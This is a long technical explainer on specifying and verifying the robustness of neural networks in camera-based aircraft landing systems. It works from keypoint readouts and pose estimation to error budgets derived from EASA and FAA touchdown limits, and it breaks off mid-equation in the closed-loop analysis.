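# How to specify robustness for the keypoint, pose and bounding-box outputs of aircraft landing networks

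## From camera image to landing guidance, and the parts of a robustness specification

A vision-based landing system uses images from an onboard camera to work out where an aircraft is relative to a runway. Aircraft normally get this information from satellite navigation or from the Instrument Landing System (ILS), a set of radio beams that mark the correct descent path. Both can fail or be jammed, and a camera depends on neither. But neural networks interpret the images, and a change in an image that a person would hardly notice can greatly shift a network's output.

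A network is robust when disturbances of its input barely change its output. Much of the theory was developed for classifiers, which assign one label to an image and are robust if that label does not change. A landing network outputs coordinates, which always change a little, so someone must decide how much change is acceptable, what reference value to measure it from, and which disturbances to consider. A robustness specification combines these decisions by requiring that, for every input in a given set, the output stay within a given tolerance of a reference value. Choosing a sensible tolerance requires knowing how the rest of the aircraft uses the output.

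### The path of one image

Daedalean, a Swiss company, built and flew a landing system of this kind. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes it in unusual detail. A forward-facing camera takes 12.3-megapixel images six times a second. A detector network draws a tight box round each runway, and a conventional tracking program links the boxes from frame to frame. Once the pilot has picked a runway, software enlarges its box to three times the size, cuts that region out and resizes it to 128 × 128 pixels. A second network turns the crop into six numbers that describe the runway's outline. Ordinary software applies a formula to convert these into the pose, another six numbers that give the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway.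 A Kalman filter, which blends noisy measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves, smooths the result. The final output resembles that of ILS, giving how far the aircraft is above or below the chosen glide slope and how far left or right it is. The pilot or autopilot steers to bring both to zero.

In March 2021 the system flew eighteen approaches in Florida. On one of them it slightly underestimated both distance and altitude because of a small error in the runway width stored in its database. The system needs this width because a wide runway far away and a narrow one close by can look the same to a single camera. The glide-slope angle still stayed within its 0.3-degree corridor. A specification for the networks would not have detected the error, because it came from the database and not from either network.

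The second network outputs six numbers: the two coordinates of the vanishing point, three angles and the distance to the runway threshold in pixels. Balduzzi and colleagues considered using runway corners instead but saw two problems. First, trees or weather can hide a corner, and the near corners drop out of view once the aircraft passes the threshold. Second, the altitude estimate depends on the angle between the runway's sidelines, so a small error in one corner can produce a large error in altitude.

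Most later designs use corners anyway. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, released about 110,000 rendered approach images covering the stretch from 6,000 to 280 metres before the threshold. They follow Daedalean's three stages, but their second stage typically finds the four corners and certain contour lines. The current pipelines they survey include detectors from the fast YOLO family combined with segmentation and geometric post-processing, small networks for embedded hardware, trackers that produce steering commands for drones, and a few systems that close the loop with guidance in simulation. Their baseline detector reaches an average precision of 0.97 when a box needs an intersection over union (shared area divided by combined area) of only 0.5 with the true one, and 0.81 when it needs 0.75. So the detector usually finds the runway but places the edges of the box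 less accurately, and these errors carry into the next stage. As *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains, the crop has to contain the whole runway and still be small enough that resizing does not blur the corners.

Some recent pipelines merge the first two stages. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, use one YOLO network to output both the box and the four corners. Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, add the runway's edge lines to the same kind of network, because a line stays partly visible after its end points have left the frame. On average, 85% of the corners and 94% of the lines are in view in their training images. They have not yet measured how the lines affect pose accuracy. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of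 a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical design that also drops the geometry, which researchers at GE Aerospace and GE Vernova drew up for an FAA-sponsored study. Its network outputs lateral distance and heading directly, and the autopilot uses them to steer after touchdown. The numbers a specification can constrain depend on which design it covers. The corner-based design is the most common and the one verification researchers have mostly studied.

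### From image to coordinates

A keypoint is a point of known ground position, such as a runway corner, that the network must locate in the image. YOLO networks output its coordinates directly. Many other networks first produce a heatmap for each keypoint, which is a grid of scores where a high score means the keypoint probably lies at that position. The target heatmap used in training has a small Gaussian bump at the keypoint's true location, and the training loss penalises the squared difference between this target and the network's heatmap.

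One way to turn the grid into a coordinate is argmax, which takes the cell with the highest score. *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) analyses a Boeing network that uses argmax to locate sixteen keypoints at the runway corners and on the painted markings. Boeing shrinks camera images from 4,000 × 3,096 pixels to 112 × 112 before the network processes them, so each heatmap cell covers roughly 36 × 28 pixels of the original, and argmax cannot locate a keypoint more finely than that.

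Soft-argmax takes a weighted average instead. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use it to get coordinates finer than one cell. With h(i, j) for the score in row i and column j, the weights and the resulting column are

P(i, j) = exp h(i, j) / Σ exp h(i′, j′)

x̂ = Σ P(i, j) · j

and the row comes out the same way. (They also rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.) *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) pairs the same operator with a vision transformer, on crops of 224 × 224 pixels.

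The two readouts fail differently. Suppose a heatmap has two peaks, one at column 10 with score 5.0 and one at column 30 with score 4.9, and negligible scores elsewhere. Argmax gives 10, while soft-argmax gives 19.5, which is between the peaks. If a disturbance swaps the two scores, argmax jumps by 20 columns, while soft-argmax moves by only one, to 20.5. Soft-argmax looks much more stable, but in this example both of its outputs are wrong, 9.5 columns from the nearest peak.

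### From coordinates to pose

The pinhole camera model ties a point on the ground to a point in the image:

λ (u, v, 1) = K (R p + t)

Here p holds the keypoint's three ground coordinates. The rotation R and translation t convert ground coordinates to camera coordinates, and together they are the pose. K is a 3 × 3 matrix containing the focal length and the image centre, and λ is the point's depth in front of the camera. Dividing by λ gives the pixel position (u, v) and makes distant objects look smaller. An object of width W seen square-on at distance d spans f·W/d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels.

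The sample scenario in *LARD 2.0* has a 60-degree field of view across 1,024 pixels, which gives a focal length f of about 887 pixels. A runway 30 metres wide then spans 95 pixels at 280 metres, about 9 at three kilometres and only between 4 and 5 at six.

Perspective-n-Point (PnP) runs the projection backwards. Given the detected pixel positions vₖ and the ground positions pₖ, it looks for the pose that minimises

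Σₖ ‖vₖ − project(pₖ; R, t)‖²

that is, the pose from which the corners ought to appear closest to where the network put them, in summed squared pixel distance. Four corners supply eight numbers for six unknowns. There is usually no exact fit, and an iterative solver such as Levenberg–Marquardt improves a starting guess step by step. Valentin and colleagues warn that at low altitude the answer becomes sensitive to small pixel errors. One common refinement gives less weight to keypoints whose position is uncertain; *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) does this for runway corners, and its position estimate can then serve as one measurement among others in a Kalman filter.

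Theau and Ducoffe ran a standard solver on 1,000 unperturbed images from the second LARD dataset. The median position error was already about 70 metres with the true corners as input, and it rose to about 201 metres with the corners their network predicted.

### The general form, and four ways to fill it in

Write f for whatever maps an image to the output of interest, X for the input set, r for the reference value and T for the output tolerance, the set of errors that count as acceptable. The specification is

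for all x in X: f(x) − r lies in T.

Whoever writes the specification must choose a value for each symbol. X is usually a set of images surrounding one undisturbed photograph, the seed image. Traditionally, it contains every image in which no pixel differs from the seed by more than some small ε. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, object that this doesn't describe real disturbances, since fog or a change of light alters pixels together rather than independently. They take the seed and several altered versions of it, and let X be every possible blend of these images (their convex hull). This represents changes in brightness and contrast exactly. It does not cover camera movement, because blending two viewpoints produces a double exposure rather than a view from between them.

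T can be an interval for each coordinate, a limit on a distance, or a polytope (a region bounded by flat faces, written as a list of linear inequalities). *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) uses one polytope over all the keypoint errors, so that the error allowed in one keypoint can depend on the errors in the others.

| Work | Input set X | Output f(x) | Reference r | Tolerance T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
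| Kouvaros and colleagues | Small noise, brightness or contrast changes | Highest heatmap cell for each keypoint | The network's own output on the seed image | Zero |
| Luo and colleagues | Blends of a seed and altered copies | Pose | Pose that PnP computes from the true keypoints | A limit on each of the six pose numbers |
| Luo and Liu | Blends of a seed and altered copies | All keypoints together | True keypoints | A polytope |
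| Theau and Ducoffe | Camera roll and contrast changes | Aircraft position | True position | 1,000 metres |

(The two Luo papers work with pictures of parked aircraft rather than runways, but the mathematics carries over.)

A specification can have all its parts filled in correctly and still not be useful. The approach images in *LARD 2.0* come as close as 280 metres to the threshold. At that distance, a tolerance of 1,000 metres would accept an estimate that puts the aircraft well past the threshold. The tolerance may be reasonable for detecting gross failures, which is how Theau and Ducoffe use it, but it is not based on how much error a landing can tolerate.

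The form also assumes that f(x) exists. A disturbed image may produce no detection, or fewer than four corners, and then PnP cannot solve for the pose. Whoever writes the specification has to decide how to treat these cases. Theau and Ducoffe assign them an error of 5,000 metres, so a missing answer always breaks the tolerance. That is defensible but not obviously right, because a pilot who gets no guidance can break off the approach, while one who gets wrong guidance may not know to. Balduzzi and colleagues analyse lost and erroneous guidance as separate hazards.

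### Why the classifier's definition does not carry over

For a classifier with correct label i, the usual condition is

score(i) > score(j) for every other label j.

If we apply this condition to heatmaps by treating each cell as a label, it does not account for how far the peak moves, because labels have no distance between them. It requires the highest-scoring cell to stay the highest, so it fails whenever some score(j) overtakes score(i), whether the peak has moved two cells or twenty. The size of the margin does not indicate this distance either, since a cell that trails by 0.1 may be next to the peak or on the far side of the image.

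With the 887-pixel focal length from above and the runway three kilometres away, an error of 2 pixels corresponds to about 7 metres on the ground, and an error of 20 pixels to about 68. A condition that treats these errors alike will either reject networks over harmless small shifts or, if someone relaxes it carelessly, allow an error of two runway widths. Kouvaros and colleagues use a strict specification that doesn't allow any keypoint to move by even one cell. Proving that a network meets it is useful, but a failure leaves open whether the network has a problem.

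### Stable, or right?

The choice of reference value gets too little attention. Comparing a network's output with its own output on the seed image tests only stability, while comparing it with the true value also tests accuracy.

For example, a runway corner lies at column 400 and the tolerance is 3 pixels. A network places the corner at column 412 on the seed image and between 411 and 413 on the disturbed images. It passes the stability test because its output stays within 1 pixel of its seed output. But it fails a test against the true value because it is wrong by at least 11 pixels on every image. At a distance of three kilometres, that error is more than the width of a 30-metre runway.

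The reverse can also happen. A second network puts the corner at 402 on the seed image and between 398 and 402 on the others. Its error never exceeds 2 pixels, so it passes the test against the true position. But its output moves by up to 4 pixels from the seed output, so it fails the stability test, although it is plainly the better network.

Accuracy and stability bounds can be derived from each other. If every output in the set, including the seed image's, is within τ of the truth, then every output is within 2τ of the seed's output. If every output is within τ of the seed's output, and the seed's output is wrong by e, then every output is within τ + e of the truth. A stability proof therefore also gives an accuracy bound once e has been measured. These results require the true corner to stay at the same pixel throughout the input set, which holds for changes in noise and brightness but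 not for images taken from different positions.

Networks can be steadily wrong in practice. Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of their error statistics because the network's errors there were clearly biased, most likely for lack of training data. Including it would have shifted the glide-slope predictions up or down. Filtering does not correct this kind of error, because their Kalman filter assumes that errors average to zero and are independent from frame to frame. Even on the runways used for training, errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or about 18 frames.

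People use the network's own output as the reference mostly because it needs no labels. Using the true values requires labels, which have errors of their own. Bougacha and colleagues found that the public database of runway corners is typically off by a few metres, which they considered enough to make an annotation unusable, and they had to recalibrate the corners separately for each image source. An error of three metres seen from 500 metres away is about 5 pixels, so with uncorrected labels, a 3-pixel tolerance at that range would mostly test the accuracy of the database.

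Pose error can also be measured against different references. Luo and colleagues compare the estimated pose with the one PnP computes from the true keypoints, which excludes the solver's own error. Theau and Ducoffe compare it with the aircraft's true position, which includes the solver's 70-metre error. Excluding the solver's error is fair when judging the network, but an aircraft in flight is subject to that error too.

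### What a proof establishes

The reachable set is the set of all outputs the network can produce from inputs in X. A specification holds exactly when every member of that set is within tolerance. Even a 128 × 128 colour crop has 49,152 input values, so nobody can list the set. There are two ways to analyse it instead.

A test runs the network on disturbed images and records the worst error found, but the real worst case can always be worse. How much worse depends heavily on the search method. In one experiment, Theau and Ducoffe allowed up to 10 degrees of camera roll plus a moderate change of contrast, and used two methods to search for the same network's worst error on each image. A standard gradient-based attack levelled off at a median error of around 500 metres, well within their 1,000-metre limit, which would have reassured anyone using that method alone. A global search that divides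 up the whole range of disturbances passed 1,000 metres within two seconds.

A typical verification tool pushes the entire input set through the network layer by layer. Wherever the exact result is too complicated to store, the tool replaces it with a simpler, larger shape that contains it. The final shape therefore contains the reachable set and is usually larger. If the shape fits inside the tolerance, the tool has proved the specification. If it doesn't, the specification may still hold, because the tool may have enlarged the shape too much. For example, suppose the network's true outputs range from 398 to 403, the tolerance allows 395 to 405, and the tool computes 394 to 407. The specification holds, but this tool cannot prove it. Luo and Liu therefore label such cases "unknown" rather than "not robust".

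A method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one. The tool in the example is sound and incomplete. It is also conservative, meaning that it rejects some acceptable cases. People also call a tolerance conservative when it is tighter than it needs to be. Safety work cannot give up soundness, and the annual verification competition's scoring reflects this. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. Completeness tends to depend on conditions. One entrant, PyRAT, is complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit "given enough time", but the competition limited time, as any real project does.

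The tools also restrict what a specification can look like. Kouvaros and colleagues state the standard problem as proving h(f(x)) > 0 for all x in X, where h must be linear. Competition tools also accept combinations of such conditions joined by "and" and "or". These specifications describe a counterexample, and the tool either finds an input that fits the description or proves that none exists.

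For a network that outputs coordinates directly, this is enough for a simple pixel tolerance. "Within 3 pixels of column 400" is the pair of linear conditions u ≥ 397 and u ≤ 403. A circular tolerance is not linear, so it has to be replaced with a polygon inside the circle, which makes the result slightly conservative. An argmax readout takes more work. The highest cell falls outside an allowed window exactly when some outside cell scores at least as high as every cell inside. On a 112 × 112 heatmap with a 7 × 7 window, one keypoint requires 12,495 alternatives of 49 inequalities each. Soft-argmax involves exponentials, which Luo and colleagues avoided by verifying a simplified substitute for the readout. Some current tools, including PyRAT, can handle the softmax function that soft-argmax uses.

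PnP is harder still, because it is an iterative solver rather than a layer of the network, and a limit in metres or degrees does not translate directly into linear conditions on the network's output. Theau and Ducoffe keep the limit in metres and search for violations, but do not prove that there are none. To obtain a proof, Luo and colleagues first have to convert the pose tolerance into pixels.

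## Deriving the allowed pose error from landing requirements

The main European and US criteria for automatic landing limit where the wheels may touch down and how often a landing may miss that area, but they do not give a pose tolerance for cameras. The derivation therefore starts from the touchdown limits and works back to a pose tolerance, which can then be converted into pixels.

### Where the wheels may touch down

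In Europe, the limits come from *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The aircraft must touch down between 60 and 823 metres past the runway threshold, with its outermost wheels no more than 21 metres from the centreline. The 21-metre limit is based on a 45-metre-wide runway, so it leaves at least 1.5 metres of pavement beyond the wheel. The landing must also stay within the aircraft's structural load limit, and the aircraft must not bank so far that a wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels.

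When wind, weight and other conditions vary as they do in service, EASA accepts a one-in-a-million chance of breaking each limit on position or load, and one in ten million for bank. It also sets requirements for when one condition stays at its worst value and the others vary as usual, accepting one in 100,000 for position and load and moving the far touchdown limit out to 914 metres. A robustness specification treats the image in much the same way as that worst-value condition. But EASA's list covers conditions such as wind, flap settings, weight and the guidance signal, not camera images, so an applicant would have to argue for treating a disturbed image this way.

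The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (May 2026) has the same touchdown limits, also at one in a million. This advisory circular takes over the airworthiness criteria of AC 120-28D, the earlier US guidance on landing in very poor visibility. Applicants may now establish the flight path with a vision system that senses the runway surface, lights or markings, after showing that this is feasible. The circular gives no accuracy figure for such a system.

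Test flights alone can't confirm a one-in-a-million rate. EASA mentions programmes of about 100 landings, which are used to validate a simulation that then supplies the statistics. The simulation needs a model of the guidance signal's errors. Both regulators publish such models for radio and satellite guidance, but a company that wants to land by camera has to build its own. It also can't simply reuse the results of an earlier approval. According to EASA's *Signal-in-space models for approach and landing simulation and fault analysis* (2022), a demonstration with one kind of guidance may not be valid for another, because their errors differ.

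### How wrong existing guidance may be

The published models at least give a camera designer something to compare with. ILS uses one radio beam, the localiser, for left-right guidance and another for the glide path. A monitor on the ground watches the localiser and raises an alert if the centreline it marks drifts too far from the real one. EASA gives these figures for the three grades of ILS:

| ILS grade | Ordinary spread of the marked centreline at the threshold (standard deviation) | Largest shift the monitor tolerates | Time to alert |
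|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3.5 m | 10.5 m | 10 s |
| II | 1.5 m | 7.5 m | 5 s |
| III | 1.5 m | 6 m | 2 s |

A shift that stays just under the monitor's limit can last for the whole approach. An aircraft may therefore follow a line that is steadily wrong by almost 6 metres, even with the best grade of ILS. For a 3-degree glide path, the monitor allows a shift of 0.3 degrees upwards and 0.225 degrees downwards.

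In satellite landing guidance, by contrast, a ground station at the airport broadcasts corrections, and the receiver continually computes an upper bound on its own position error. If the bound exceeds an alert limit, the guidance becomes unavailable. In the FAA models, the alert limits are 10 metres vertically and 40 metres laterally. The trade magazine Coordinates gives the same lateral limit for another kind of satellite approach, which brings the aircraft down to 200 feet.

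It would be a mistake to copy the 40 metres into a pose tolerance. An aircraft that far from the centreline is off the side of a 45-metre runway. The figure works because actual errors are normally far smaller, and because automatic landings have to meet a further condition. For every possible size of error E, the FAA requires

P(bad landing given E) × P(no detection given E) < 10⁻⁵

An error that would ruin half of all landings is therefore acceptable only if the monitor misses it less than once in 50,000 times. The applicant must assume that the fault has happened, however rare it is, much as a robustness proof assumes that the disturbance has happened.

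For a camera, the detection term is the difficult one. Valentin and colleagues check whether the detected keypoints fit the known shape of the runway, but note that the check fails if the errors are perfectly correlated, because the wrong keypoints can still fit. Until a designer can show a detection rate for the disturbances in the input set, the cautious assumption is that none are detected and the landing must be safe despite the resulting errors (discussed further in the section on rejecting bad estimates).

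### Splitting the error between navigation and control

An aircraft can be off the centreline because it misjudges its position or because the autopilot does not hold the path exactly. The two parts add up by definition:

true position − desired position = (true position − estimated position) + (estimated position − desired position)

The left side is the total system error. On the right, the first bracket is the navigation error and the second is the flight technical error, which is the aircraft's deviation from the path as measured by its own instruments.

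Suppose the camera system places the aircraft 5 metres to the left of where it really is. The autopilot steers until the estimated offset from the centreline is zero, which puts the aircraft 5 metres right of the centreline. The flight technical error is then zero and the display shows no deviation, but the total error is 5 metres.

The approach-tracking criteria in the FAA circular require, for example, that below 300 feet the aircraft stay close to the indicated course 95% of the time. The indicated course is the one given by the guidance, so this criterion limits only flight technical error. An aircraft guided by a camera with a steady bias could meet it on every approach while heading towards the grass beside the runway.

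An illustrative budget shows how the touchdown limit turns into a tolerance. The outermost wheels must stay within 21 metres of the centreline. For a large airliner whose outer wheels are 12 metres apart, half that width comes off, and the middle of the landing gear may be 15 metres out. Give 6 metres of this to flight technical error and 4 metres to the ordinary error of the vision system on undisturbed images. Direct addition leaves

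15 − 6 − 4 = 5 metres

for whatever a disturbed image adds. The 6 and the 4 are invented for the example. A real project would get them from simulations of its autopilot and from flight data.

The error allowance left for disturbed images depends heavily on the runway and the aircraft. On a 30-metre runway, the same 1.5-metre edge clearance would put the wheel limit 13.5 metres from the centreline. A light aircraft with wheels 3 metres apart would then have a total allowance of 12 metres, with only 2 left for disturbed images. The airliner would have a total of 7.5 metres. Its ordinary errors alone exceed this, so it could not meet the limit however small the tolerance for disturbed images.

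The tolerance also depends on the reference value. It is 5 metres when the reference is the network's own output on the seed image. Against the true position, it is 4 + 5 = 9 metres, which includes the ordinary error. Using 5 metres against the true position subtracts the ordinary error twice, while using 9 metres against the seed output fails to subtract it at all. If the reference is the pose that PnP computes from the true keypoints, the solver's own error must also fit within the 4 metres.

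### Why root-sum-square gives too much

Engineers often combine errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. With the same figures, the amount left for disturbed images is

√(15² − 6² − 4²) = √173 ≈ 13 metres

which is more than twice as generous. The method has a sound basis when errors are random and independent, because their variances then add. A large error of one kind rarely coincides with a large error of another kind in the same direction, and the budget can count on partial cancellation.

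Adversarial errors may not average out over the approach or be independent of the other errors. A robustness specification covers every image in a set without assigning probabilities to them, so a proof with a 13-metre tolerance allows a 13-metre error to the same side on every frame. An attacker could cause such an error by painting false markings beside the runway. Low sun or wet pavement could also cause one, because both persist from frame to frame. The error may also be in the same direction as the others. If a crosswind is already pushing the aircraft to the right, the disturbance could push it right too, for a total of 13 + 6 + 4 = 23 metres.

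The problem remains even without assuming the worst case. Suppose the 6-metre and 4-metre errors follow bell curves, and each exceeds its limit once in a million landings. Together they have a standard deviation of about 1.5 metres. If disturbed images add a steady 13 metres, the aircraft has less than 2 metres to spare, and roughly one landing in ten ends outside the limit, when the requirement allows only one in a million.

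There is a defensible position in between, and it resembles what the FAA circular does with satellite faults. It allows the applicant to treat the fault as "bias-like" for the whole landing, since that is the worst case, and adds it as a constant to the random spread of the fault-free errors. In the example, this means combining only the two ordinary errors by root-sum-square:

15 − √(6² + 4²) ≈ 7.8 metres

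If the worst-case rate of one in 100,000 applies, the same bell curves allow about 8.7 metres. To allow more than the 5 metres given by direct addition, the designer must show that flight technical error and ordinary vision error are independent, and must know their distributions far out in the tails. The correlated and biased errors in Daedalean's tests give some reason for doubt. Direct addition requires only that the limits hold, so 5 metres is the safer starting point for a system without a long service record.

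### Bias, noise and brief jumps

How long an error lasts matters about as much as how large it is. As a rough model, suppose an aircraft closes any lateral offset it sees with a time constant of T seconds. If the estimate is suddenly wrong by E metres and stays wrong for t seconds, the aircraft moves off course by

E × (1 − e^(−t/T))

With T at 10 seconds and E at 10 metres, one bad frame from a camera that takes six images a second moves the aircraft about 0.2 metres. An error that lasts 3 seconds moves it 2.6 metres, and after 30 seconds it has moved 9.5 metres, nearly the full error. (Real aircraft have to bank to move sideways, and a Kalman filter changes the response again, so these are only orders of magnitude.)

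The official signal models reflect this. In EASA's ILS model, the centreline has a fixed misalignment, which the autopilot follows all the way down. The model adds noise with a time constant of half a second, which mostly averages out. A fault is modelled as a ramp that grows until the monitor responds, and the applicant has to try different start times and rates to find the most harmful combination. Satellite guidance adds sudden steps, which happen when a satellite rises, sets or drops out. Its noise is also much slower than that of ILS. For the type of service meant for landing in the worst visibility, the noise has a natural period of about three minutes. This is longer than the last thousand feet of descent take, so the noise behaves much like a bias during a single landing.

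A specification of the form "for all x in X" covers one image at a time, so it cannot distinguish an error on a single frame from the same error on every frame. Unless the designer adds an assumption about how long errors last, the tolerance has to be small enough to be acceptable as a constant bias, which here means 5 metres.

To allow larger errors for short periods, a designer could set a two-part limit, such as up to 5 metres at any time and up to 10 metres for no more than half a second. The requirement would then apply to a sequence of images, which makes it harder to prove. Brief errors can also cause problems even when the aircraft hardly moves. Errors that alternate from side to side cancel in their effect on position but can produce alternating steering commands, and the FAA circular rules out guidance that generates sustained oscillating commands.

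### Which axes?

The landing limits refer to the runway: how far along it, how far to the side, how high. PnP returns its answer in camera coordinates. In the notation of the previous section, the camera's position in runway coordinates is

c = −Rᵀt

and it depends on the rotation R as well as the translation t. Suppose t is exactly right and the heading in R is wrong by 0.1 degrees. At 3 kilometres, c is then wrong sideways by 5.2 metres, more than the whole remainder. At 280 metres the same heading error shifts c by only half a metre. A tolerance on t alone would accept both. A specification should therefore limit c, or else limit t and R jointly.

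Within runway axes, one limit on total distance is a poor choice because the directions matter so unequally. The FAA circular includes a worked example in which a hypothetical aircraft touches down 1,500 feet past the threshold on average, with a standard deviation of 220 feet, from a 3-degree glide path. The near limit at 200 feet is 1,300 feet short of the average. To keep short landings to one in 100,000, about 940 feet of that has to remain for ordinary scatter. This leaves around 360 feet, or 110 metres, for a steady error along the runway. But on a 3-degree path, 110 metres along the runway correspond to just under 6 metres of height. (This ignores the flare, in which the aircraft raises its nose just before touchdown, often with the help of a radio altimeter.)

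The example aircraft can tolerate a steady error of about 110 metres in distance, 6 in height or, with the earlier budget, 5 to the side. A spherical error bound small enough to enforce the sideways limit would reject nearly all acceptable errors in distance, where camera-based estimates are least accurate. Because the limits differ so much by direction, a single figure for position error is also hard to interpret. Theau and Ducoffe's median error of 70 metres with perfect corners might be acceptable if almost all of it lies along the approach, but if a tenth of it lies sideways, that is 7 metres, which exceeds the 5-metre limit.

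Separate limits on each axis are better, but they ignore how errors combine. If the distance is wrong by 100 metres and the height by 5, the effects on the glide-path angle nearly cancel when the errors have the same sign and add up to nearly double when they don't. The two errors cancelled on the Daedalean flight with the wrong runway width in its database. That estimate passed a limit on the angle but might have failed separate limits in metres. The angle is the better measure for following the glide path, but for the flare the aircraft needs its height in metres, which can be wrong even when the angle is right.

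### Metres or degrees, and how the limits tighten

ILS measures deviations as angles, so a fixed limit on the instrument gets narrower in metres as the aircraft approaches. This suits a camera, because an error of a given number of pixels is also roughly a fixed angle. The FAA criteria set the lateral limits in microamps, the unit of the current that moves the needle on a traditional ILS display, where 150 is full scale. Using EASA's figure for signal sensitivity at the threshold, and assuming a 3-degree path and a localiser antenna 3 kilometres beyond the threshold, they come to:

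| Height | Distance to threshold | Limit | In metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 5.5 km | 50 microamps | 101 |
| Just above 300 ft | 1.5 km | 50 microamps | 53 |
| Just below 300 ft | 1.5 km | 25 microamps | 26 |
| About 50 ft | 0 | 25 microamps | 18 |

The last row allows more error than the whole 15-metre budget, only 6 metres of which are for flight technical error, so the touchdown requirement sets the limit close to the ground.

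In the table, the limit is still 18 metres at the threshold because the angle is measured from the antenna, which stands beyond the far end of the runway. If a designer measured a fixed angle from the threshold, the allowed error would shrink to zero there and every system would fail. The vertical criteria avoid this problem by including a minimum limit in feet. From 300 feet down to the flare, the limit is the greater of 35 microamps (about 0.17 degrees on a 3-degree path) and 12 feet. The 12-foot limit applies below a height of about 215 feet.

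A pose tolerance could follow the same pattern. If 5 metres apply at the threshold, then

5 × (1 + d/3,000) metres

at d metres before it gives 10 metres at 3 kilometres and 15 at six. The argument for looser limits far out is that the aircraft has time to correct. But that holds only if the estimate improves on the way in, and how much time is enough depends on the autopilot. The slope of this formula copies ILS geometry and does not follow from the touchdown limits. Analysis of the full guidance loop, covered in the next section, can test whether it is tight enough.

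### Measuring rotation error

If R is the true rotation and R̂ the estimate, the size of the error as a single angle is

θ = arccos((trace(R̂ᵀR) − 1) / 2)

The orientation error θ is the angle of the single rotation that would turn the estimated orientation into the true one. It doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and it correctly puts headings of 359° and 1° only 2° apart. For small errors, θ² is roughly the sum of the squared errors in roll, pitch and heading.

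For landing, the single angle θ has the same weakness as a single distance, because an error of the same size matters more about some axes than others. At a touchdown speed of 70 metres a second, an aircraft that points 1 degree away from its direction of travel moves sideways over its wheels at 1.2 metres a second. This puts a side load on the landing gear, which EASA limits. One degree of roll lowers a wing tip 30 metres from the fuselage by half a metre, which matters only when the wing is already low. A limit on θ would have to be tight enough for whichever axis matters most. With separate limits on roll, pitch and heading, the designer can base each limit on the consequences of an error in that angle. The known mathematical problems with these angles occur only when the aircraft points almost straight up or down, so they don't affect landing.

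Many aircraft take their attitude from inertial sensors and would use the camera only for position, so the specification may not need to limit rotation error directly. The analysis must still include rotation errors because c depends on R.

### What vision projects use so far

Most published work on vision-based landing starts from what the network can achieve, not from what landing requires. Valentin and colleagues report average corner errors as low as 0.5 pixels and well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, but they do not derive a limit on pose error from touchdown requirements. The user sets the threshold of their rule for rejecting estimates according to how many false alarms are tolerable. Theau and Ducoffe's 1,000-metre limit is for gross failures. Daedalean's 0.3-degree corridor for the glide slope is closer to operational practice and is about the size of the shift that an ILS monitor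 tolerates.

Regulators fix the size of the touchdown area and the acceptable rate of misses. The designer must still judge whether a disturbed camera image counts as a normal or a worst-case condition, how long a disturbance may last, how the tolerance widens with distance, and how to divide the error budget between the autopilot and the vision system. The division can matter most. If better control reduces flight technical error from 6 metres to 4, the allowance for disturbed images rises from 5 metres to 7, a 40% gain with no change to the network.

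## Testing the allowed error in the guidance and control loop

The budget in the previous section adds errors as if each had a fixed size. In flight, the autopilot reacts to every estimate, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes its next image from the new position. The effect of a pose error can therefore fade, persist or grow, depending on the controller and on how the error changes over time. To check whether the 5-metre allowance for disturbed images is safe, a designer has to include the error in the loop and compute where the aircraft can go.

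### How an aircraft responds to a wrong estimate

Let y be the aircraft's true distance from the centreline in metres and e the error of the estimate, so the autopilot works with y + e. Suppose it steers back at a rate proportional to that number:

y′ = −k(y + e), with |e| ≤ 5

Here y′ is the rate at which y changes, and k sets how briskly the aircraft corrects. Solving the equation and assuming the worst error at every moment gives

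|y(t)| ≤ |y(0)| · exp(−kt) + 5 · (1 − exp(−kt))

The first term is what remains of the starting offset, and the second is the most the errors can have added. With k = 0.1 per second (the 10-second time constant from the previous section), a starting offset of 10 metres and 30 seconds of flight, the bound is 0.5 + 4.75, or about 5.2 metres. As the flight continues, the bound falls towards 5 metres but never goes below it.

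A constant bias passes through in full, as before, while fast oscillations mostly average out. If e = 5 sin(ωt), the aircraft ends up swinging with an amplitude of

5k / √(k² + ω²)

which is 0.16 metres when the error repeats every 2 seconds, 3.5 metres when it repeats every minute, and 4.7 metres when it repeats every three minutes.

In this model, errors of up to 5 metres never displace the aircraft by more than 5 metres, which is consistent with the static budget. The previous section suggested letting the tolerance grow with distance d, as 5 × (1 + d/3,000) metres. Under that formula, an aircraft that flies in from 6 kilometres at 70 metres a second could cross the threshold 6.2 metres off the centreline, because it is still recovering from the larger errors allowed further out. Replacing the initial 5 in the formula with about 4 would bring the displacement back to 5 metres. At 10 metres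 a second, the original formula gives 5.2 metres, slightly over the limit.

The one-line model also leaves out inertia. Real aircraft have to turn before they move sideways, so they can overshoot. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, give the full equations of a controller for a simulated landing. For small deviations at their approach speed, the sideways motion reduces to

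y″ = −1.1 y′ − (y + e)

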